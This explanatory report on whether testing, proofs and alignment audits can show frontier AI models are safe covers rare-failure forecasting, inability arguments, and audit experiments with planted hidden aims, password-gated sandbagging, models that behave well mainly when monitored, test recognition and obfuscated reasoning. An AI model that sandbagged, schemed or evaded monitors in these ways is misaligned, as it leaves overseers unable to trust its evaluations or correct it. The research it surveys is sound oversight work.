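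Developers also put several safeguards around a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring its users. Suppose that each of three safeguards has passed 10,000 tests, so that each has a bound of 0.03 per cent. If they fail independently, all three will fail together at most about three times in 100 billion. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reports that when the assessor cannot assume independence, the tests of the three parts only add up to 30,000, and the bound is one in 10,000. Experience with ordinary software supports this caution, since versions of the same program written by separate teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, an odd request that gets past a model's training may also get past the filter.

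Another reply is that testers can estimate rare failures without waiting for them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a prompt that is normally refused may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous sentence even if it never appears. They do this for every prompt in a test set and rank the results. The highest probabilities rise as the set grows, and after a logarithmic transformation the trend is close to a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest values and extend it to a much larger set.

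The researchers tested this method on versions of Claude from 2024, with prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were too low 34 per cent of the time. If a regulator caps risk at one in a million, a system with a forecast risk of one in a million may therefore have a true risk ten times higher.

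Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. A model with 10 million uses a day has more than 3 billion a year, over 3 million times the size of a 1,000-prompt test. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking would mean generating millions or billions of prompts. They also drew their test prompts from the same source as the prompts they were forecasting, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failed attempts. The method is a good way to find out that a refusal is less reliable than it looks, but using it to support a strict limit depends on an extrapolation they have not tested.

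A related technique, importance sampling, makes harmful answers artificially common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 such samples gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. The same tenfold reduction would cut 30 million years of testing to 3 million.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object that forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues carry no guarantee. Their own method searches for harmful answers to one fixed prompt and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. The total can never exceed the true chance of a harmful answer to that prompt. A regulator could therefore use it to refuse a model, but would need an upper limit on that chance to approve one.

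### Proof instead of tests

A mathematical proof of safety would make sampling unnecessary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes requiring developers of sufficiently dangerous or capable systems to supply guarantees strong enough to justify high confidence, as builders of critical infrastructure do. It argues that research could plausibly produce such guarantees for AI systems that remain competitive with systems that lack them.

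Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and a definition of the harm. Littlewood and Strigini raised the main objection in 1993: a proof covers the description, and the real product may differ from it. A bridge designer allows for an imperfect description by using thicker steel, but software has no equivalent. A language model adds the problem of describing its readers, because nobody has equations for what a person will do after reading a page of advice. A proof that a model never prints any recipe on a list of poisons would also remain correct if the model explained one of those recipes in different words.

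Nazeri and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that verification had advanced significantly for simpler kinds of neural network, but that existing techniques did not readily apply to large language models. One obstacle is the number of possible answers. A model that chooses among 100,000 word fragments at each step can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-fragment answers. Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. A bank might prove that no payment leaves its system without a clerk's approval, but this would not rule out a model persuading the clerk to approve one.

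### Why weakness matters

The rule of three does not take a model's capability into account. Ten thousand clean runs give the same bound of 0.03 per cent for a chatbot from 2020 as for the best model of December 2026. A regulator who accepted only clean tests as evidence and set a strict limit on disasters would have to withdraw every widely used general model, old or new, which goes far beyond what most supporters of a cap have in mind. Hardly anyone fears that the 2020 chatbot will kill 1,000 people, because it seems too weak to do so.

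Knowing that a model is weak is the kind of prior knowledge the Bayesian calculation requires, and testers can check for weakness with far fewer runs. Kaur explains that a clean result is strong evidence when a dangerous model would very probably have failed the test. In Kaur's invented example, a team's attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, while a fixed list of prompts might need about 4,400 clean results to do the same. The team can learn its success rate only by attacking a model already known to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a check.

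This kind of test suits dangerous skills because a model that has such a skill should show it often. If any model able to complete a crucial step in making a weapon would succeed at least one time in ten, 29 failed attempts in a row are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the tested model lacks the ability. The conclusion holds only if the model was really trying and the harm depends on that step. Once a model starts to succeed, its developer has to show that it will almost never misuse the skill or help anyone else to do so, and failure-free tests would again have to cover thousands or millions of years' worth of use.

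## Tests of whether a model is too weak to cause serious harm

A few dozen failed attempts can be good evidence that a model lacks a particular skill. In an inability argument, the developer goes further and claims that the model cannot cause a particular harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) offers a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. It derives each simplified test, or proxy task, from a specific way someone could use the model to cause the harm.

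Suppose the harm is an attack that shuts down a region's hospitals. The attackers would have to break into their network, take over one machine after another, and disable the important ones before anyone reacted. If the model never gets beyond the first machine in tests, its developer can argue that it could not carry out the attack alone. But a criminal who can already spread through a network might use the model for the rest, so the model's lack of that skill protects the hospitals only if likely attackers lack it too. The developer also needs a margin for later improvements, like the one in the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues. They did not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-future systems.

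### What a failed test shows

Passing a test shows that a model has a skill, but failing may only mean that the testers handled the model badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, conclude that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model.

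A margin can cover improvements like this only if the developer can guess how large they will be. Developers usually watch for a milder ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be small, or that both may appear together. A model might also fail a test on purpose. Training it on worked examples can expose this, but not for kinds of attack that no human has thought of, because there are no examples to train on.

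How much this matters depends on who might cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, testers need to find only the abilities that attackers could find. Testers can work with a version of the model without safety training and can train it for the task, which attackers cannot do unless they have the weights. Testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not outdo a hostile state. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had found. An inability argument is therefore strongest against novices, and "never" seems too strong there if the testers were far more resourceful than any novice.

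Tests may show that a model can do something dangerous, or give good grounds for thinking that it can't. Often they do neither, and the developer reports that it can't rule out the ability. Because the developer has the burden of proof, a cap would exclude that model too.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for cyberattack capability. A model is High if it removes the main obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out entire attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

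Until the end of 2025, OpenAI rated all its models below High. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and for the first time treated a model as High in this area. It did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

AISI, the British institute, soon had more direct evidence from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Still, developers could no longer argue that models are unable to complete a long attack.

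In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. This came about seven months after OpenAI had given a model a precautionary High rating. OpenAI released a public version of Astra that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so any assurance about that risk now comes from Astra's safeguards and not from the model being too weak.

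A cap that admitted only models shown to be below High would permit OpenAI's models up to about the end of 2025. Drawing the line at Critical instead would permit them up to the summer of 2026, so the choice of definition makes a large difference. The ratings also go out of date, because OpenAI judged its 2025 models with the supporting software of the time. The history of GPT-4 Turbo is a reason to test them again with today's software.

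### Biological and chemical weapons

In biology, developers stopped relying on the inability argument earlier, and on less evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it added stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer.

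An experiment from the same summer gives some idea of whether the caution was necessary. Models were already beating experts on written tests about laboratory procedures, but those tests don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) therefore tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on a series of tasks like those needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have either help from AI models or only the internet. Of the people with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

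The trial is the largest public one of its kind, and it counts against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn a novice into a competent virologist. But only about four people in one group and five in the other succeeded. With so few successes, a rough calculation suggests that AI help could have nearly doubled a novice's chance of success, or lowered it. The group with AI help also did better on four of the five separate tasks, though never by enough to rule out luck. The trial tested only novices, so it doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist. Developers had moved on to stronger models by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

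Anthropic now uses two thresholds for these weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It protects its strongest models as if they had crossed CB-1. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. That judgment is an inability argument about a model that was then at the frontier. Barnett and Thiergart trust this kind of argument least, because nobody can train a model on examples of weapons that don't exist to see how good it gets.

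For known weapons, a cap that allowed only models shown to be too weak to cause serious harm would permit models from before about May 2025. A regulator persuaded by the trial might also permit the mid-2025 models, at least where novices are the only concern. For novel weapons, the cap would permit Mythos 5 if the regulator accepted Anthropic's judgment.

### AI research

The danger from a model that is good at AI research is indirect. Each model shortens the wait for the next one, which leaves people less time to check it.

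In November 2025 evaluators could still make a straightforward argument that a model was too weak to cause serious harm. METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk step towards automating AI research, and towards a model that copies itself and survives outside its developer's control. Part of the evidence was the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated it at 2 hours and 42 minutes, and thought the true figure lay between 75 minutes and just under six hours. Research projects take weeks or months, so even the upper figure left a wide margin. OpenAI's legal and communications team had to approve METR's account, which is a reason for some caution.

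METR's test soon began to run short of long tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The change of collection alone raised by 55 per cent METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5 could complete.

A month later METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) explains that the range is wide because METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved several of the hardest. The upper end was therefore the least certain, and an inability argument depends on it. In May METR said that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. Its June results for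 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. If testers count a cheat as a failure, they may miss a skill that the model has, but if they count it as a success, they credit the model with work it didn't do.

A margin depends on forecasts, and these have fared little better. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Cotra guessed in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, when she worked at METR, she thought that guess was much too low. A separate group measures how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it had predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028. The group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes,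 and reports that Astra has come close to exhausting this set of tests too.

METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results under a title that includes the words "getting harder to measure". Astra now completes tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Models did worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were on the borderline at this work, while those from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

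OpenAI's own records point the same way. *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. By that measure, the agents that Astra's makers were using still failed at most tasks in both ranges. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's tests and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what models can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. One weakness in his case is that staff may give models different tasks as the models improve, which OpenAI itself mentions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the new tasks are harder, the success rate will understate the improvement.

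A model's poor judgment is not enough to support an inability argument about research, because people supply the judgment it lacks. Researchers at OpenAI credit humans with most of the key ideas behind Astra, but the agents still save them a great deal of work. A model can speed up research considerably without being able to do it alone, much as the criminal in the hospital example can use a model that would fail by itself.

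### Has AI doubled the pace?

Anthropic's threshold allows for this because it concerns the pace of research, not the AI's independence. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development. The doubling counts only if it lasts and comes from AI, since a company can also move faster by hiring or buying more computers.

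In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no such doubling, writing publicly that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

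METR based its own estimate on eleven weeks inside Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The figure measured from test scores was 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with that model, gave 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not released.

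The result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR guesses about 80 per cent. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's best guesses and still deny that AI had doubled its pace, but the figures are too uncertain to prove it right. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*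 reports that Cotra, who read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, thinks the company has crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of rapid acceleration who complained that the report "is missing too much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by saying that the details would help others go faster. He may well be right, but a regulator that had to approve a model could not accept evidence it was not allowed to see.

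A cap that allowed only models shown unable to double the pace of progress would clearly permit models up to about November 2025, when METR made its low-risk finding. It would exclude Anthropic's models of July 2026 and everything after them. The models released in between are harder to place, because no one had shown at the time that they had doubled the pace, but METR's later figures put them in a period when progress was already faster.

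### How recent a model the argument can cover

| Danger | Latest models with a good inability argument | First models in serious doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Early 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| Doubling the pace of AI research | November 2025 | Anthropic's models of July 2026 |
| Large-scale cyberattacks (OpenAI's High) | End of 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
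| Attacks on well-defended critical systems (OpenAI's Critical) | Summer 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 |
| Novel biological and chemical weapons (CB-2) | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026, in Anthropic's judgment | None by June 2026 |

A model that anyone may use for anything has to pass the test for every danger the regulator counts, so the cap depends on the earliest date at which leading models stopped passing one of them. If the regulator counts help with known weapons and accepts only arguments that a model is too weak to cause harm, that date is the spring of 2025. The cap would then set leading models back by more than a year and a half and withdraw almost all of those now in service. Small, cheap models built since then might stay, because the argument depends on a model's abilities, not its age.

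A regulator concerned only with novel weapons and attacks on critical systems would reach a much later date, around the summer of 2026. Astra would still fail, and a successor could not pass on the grounds that it was too weak to cause serious harm. For these models, a developer has to argue either that the safeguards will hold or that the model would not cause the harm even if it could.

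## Experiments on whether audits find hidden faults

A developer who argues that a capable model would not cause harm has to know how it behaves when nobody is checking. The usual way to find out is an alignment audit, which investigates whether a model has unwanted aims or habits. Auditors question the model, put it in situations where misconduct would benefit it, and sometimes examine its internal workings. If they find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed a fault, and with an ordinary model nobody can tell which.

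Researchers therefore plant faults themselves. They train a model to have a hidden aim or habit, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and see whether the auditors find it. They call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

### Games with human auditors

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden aim of pleasing the automated system that scores answers during training. They instilled the aim partly with invented documents, then trained the model to conceal it under questioning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one technique that worked was to break the model's internal activity into separate concepts and look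 at which ones were active. Another technique from the study was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model that has learned to hide something in one role may still reveal it in another.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. Every team investigated the same faulty model, so the game did not measure how often auditors would report a fault in a model that had none.

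*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a harder game, led by AISI, that did include harmless models. A model sandbags when it hides its true ability during tests, so the result is also relevant to whether developers can trust a model's failure on a test of dangerous skills. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Two of them did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally, though the red team could give odd habits to any of the five models to distract the investigators.

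A blue team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours questioning the five models, reading their answers and measuring their internal activity. It classified only one correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. A regulator who followed its verdicts would have withdrawn three harmless models and approved a faulty one. The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. In an earlier practice round, when the red team had made only a token effort to fool the blue team, the simpler methods had mostly worked.

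The blue team did better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question always restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But a developer making an inability argument only needs to know what the model can do, which it can measure after the training. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with a planted password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms for some other reason. Their tests all had clear right answers, which a developer would not have for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. With one blue team and ten models, they could not estimate a reliable detection rate.

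### A benchmark with 56 planted models

To get such a rate, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the same audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. One model, for example, favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents about the model as training data. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which makes 56 models.

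The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
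| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message, written by a second AI | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words for the model's replies, written by a second AI | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| A method of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

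The three best techniques did not help until the second AI took over writing inputs. Without the second AI, the agent often ignored them. It never used text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Some tools also misled the agent. The honesty method made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued those. When a summary described the planted behaviour, a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, the agent mistook it for flattery.

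A well-chosen tool could still make a large difference. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The auditing agent found this in one of 16 audits through ordinary conversation, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Across tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent on models that learned the behaviours from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2 per cent on models that learned the same behaviours from conversations and received the stronger training, and on these no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of planted model best matches how hard future frontier models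 will be to audit.

These rates may understate what audits can find, because a stronger agent with more time might do better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published in November 2026, also raises doubt about whether the behaviours were all planted successfully. It reports a screening of 13 smaller models from the same benchmark. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. A new auditing technique then worked on all seven. This is an advance, though the screening had removed the models with faint behaviours, which are probably the hardest to audit.

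In other respects the rates overstate how often auditors would find faults in ordinary models. The agent knew that there was a planted behaviour to find, and it had ten guesses. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know whether it has a fault or what kind, and if the model is sound, all ten guesses would be wrong. Knowing what to look for can matter a great deal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only talk to the model missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom the loyalty was to.

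### Planted faults and natural ones

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the usual way of planting faults makes them too easy to find. They used 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about military matters. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

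Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41 per cent of the time on average, but only about 11 per cent of the time in models that had acquired it during their ordinary later training instead of in an extra stage afterwards. Natural faults are more likely to arise during ordinary training, so audits that rely on a model's internal activity may do much worse on real models than on the usual test models with planted faults. The tools also worked best when auditors could compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a new frontier model often do not have. The experiment used models with only about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and Szablewski and colleagues call for a repeat with larger models and more serious faults.

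Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined published models and found that narrow training had damaged many of them. One kind of model, which had learned to answer only yes or no to whether someone should buy a car, could no longer give reasons when asked, which made it harder to audit. Across 19 models from the set with the three quirks, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Frontier models haven't been damaged in this way, so such a tool might work better on them than results from models with planted faults suggest.

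Another approach is to let a fault develop with less direct instruction. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues gave an open model, Kimi K2.6, traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce, such as a strong drive to help as many people as possible. They showed it no examples of misconduct, then rewarded it for doing its work well and following company rules, some of which made it less helpful to users. Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when unmonitored, depending on the setting. Afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points.

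The rewards neither encouraged nor discouraged this gap, because every rewarded task took place under monitoring. In two of the three settings, a model without the traits showed no such gap after the same training. The effect appeared fully in one other model, partly in a second, and not at all in the Nemotron models that the researchers tried. The experiment shows that a developer can reward good conduct throughout training and still produce a model that behaves well mainly when it is monitored, but it does not show that today's frontier models have this fault.

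### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus wrote during a test that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to check whether it was paying attention. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability by asking nine frontier models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

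*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. The researchers found that a question that brings out this ability in one model may work badly on another, so they chose the questions separately for each model, which raised some scores by up to 0.08.

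A high score shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not think about this unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, provided that the models answer honestly, which no one has checked. The real conversations came from public collections and may differ from a company's own traffic.

A model's written answers are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test questions and real conversations. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that it had noticed. The strength of the internal signal on a question was only weakly correlated with whether the model remarked on being tested, with correlations always below 0.19. Some of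 the internal difference may reflect style, since test questions seldom read like casual chat. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model for alignment because the model too often remarked that it was being tested.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Its good conduct in those scenarios had depended partly on recognising that they were tests.

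A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined training against scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a model's own aims. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and this affected how often it misbehaved. If a model misbehaves less after such training, the training may have removed the habit or may only have made the model better at spotting the tests.

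In March 2026 OpenAI reported that o3 had come to recognise alignment tests more often before it received any safety training. During a stretch of training that rewarded only ability, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training contained no such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability. Any later safety training therefore started with a model that already often recognised the tests researchers would use to judge the result, so a lower rate of misconduct on those tests is weaker evidence that the training worked.

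Over the same stretch of training, misconduct rose or stayed about as high in many of the alignment tests. Between the end of that stretch and o3's release, results varied by test. In a test where the model was under pressure to falsify a log, misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and written reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. In another, where a high score would count against deploying the model, misconduct rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent and such reasoning rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent.

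The results on the log could mean that the model had learned to behave properly for the right reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In March, OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell which. It is also unclear whether this reasoning will keep growing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that the amount rose across successive versions in the o3 line, but was no higher in GPT-5.5, a later model, than in a late o3 version.

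### Reasoning that people can read

Much of the evidence about o3 comes from its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This text is one of the main sources of monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. If two models behave equally well in a test, an auditor may be able to tell only from their reasoning that one followed the rules because it accepted them and the other because it expected someone to check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several rival companies, AISI and elsewhere, calls monitoring this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" in its title.

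Audits that rely on reading a model's reasoning already show signs of fragility. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight or scoring outside the task, and researchers needed extensive manual review to notice. OpenAI also warns that training directly against such reasoning may make a model better at avoiding detection rather than improve its motives.

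*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets two conditions for a safety case that depends on reading a model's reasoning. The reasoning must stay readable, and the developer must show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. The second condition is becoming harder to meet, since GPT-6 Astra can do much longer tasks without written reasoning than forecasters had expected. If models can do more without writing anything down, a chain of thought that shows no sign of danger is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

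### What a clean audit is worth

The hopeful reading of these experiments is that audits already catch many faults and are improving quickly. Better use of existing techniques raised the success rate from 35.5 to 58 per cent, with a small model doing the auditing. The sceptical reading is that researchers have mostly looked for planted faults in weaker models, and that natural faults in stronger models will be harder to find. The evidence that planted faults are always easier to find is mixed, as the damaged models show. But if a regulator requires strong assurance, even the best detection rates leave a lot of doubt, whether or not planted faults are easier to find.

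Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 50 per cent chance of having a serious hidden fault. Suppose also, generously, that auditors never raise a false alarm and find real faults 58 per cent of the time, as the agent did with its best tool. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a fault to about 30 per cent. If auditors find only 22.2 per cent of faults, the average rate for the hardest models with planted faults, a clean audit lowers the chance only to about 44 per cent. For a clean audit to lower it to one in a thousand, auditors could miss only about one fault in a thousand.

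*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) corrects audit results for missed failures. If C is the number of successes, X the number of failures that auditors found, and p the chance that they find any given failure, the corrected success rate is C/(C + X/p). With 980 successes and 20 failures found, the raw rate is 98 per cent. If auditors find one failure in five, there were probably 100 failures, and the corrected rate is about 91 per cent. When p is unknown, the raw rate is only an upper limit on the true success rate. In the paper's simplified model, if p falls as models grow, the raw rate can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero. If p rises, the gap between the raw rate and true alignment can close.

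Experiments with planted faults can measure p for those faults, compare auditing methods on the same models, and expose methods that fail. They can't measure p for faults that arise naturally in a stronger model, because nobody knows which faults are there. A regulator could partly address this by requiring developers to plant several kinds of fault in copies of the model under review and publish how many the auditors found. This would measure p in a model of the right strength, but only for faults that someone had thought of in advance.

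## Safety assessments of released models and their outside reviews

Developers release models without knowing how many faults their audits miss. They publish a judgement of the remaining risk, with their reasons, instead of a detection rate. Some of these judgements appear in the system card for a single model. In risk reports, companies argue more generally that their models, as people actually use them, are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. These documents contain the best arguments that some current systems are safe enough to stay in use, and a few outside reviewers have now checked parts of the documents.

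### Anthropic's three claims

Anthropic's reports on misalignment are mostly about sabotage. A model that writes much of the code for an AI company or a government could plant security flaws in it, or slant the advice that officials act on. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through such sabotage to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic argued that this judgement would also hold for future models within a specified scope.

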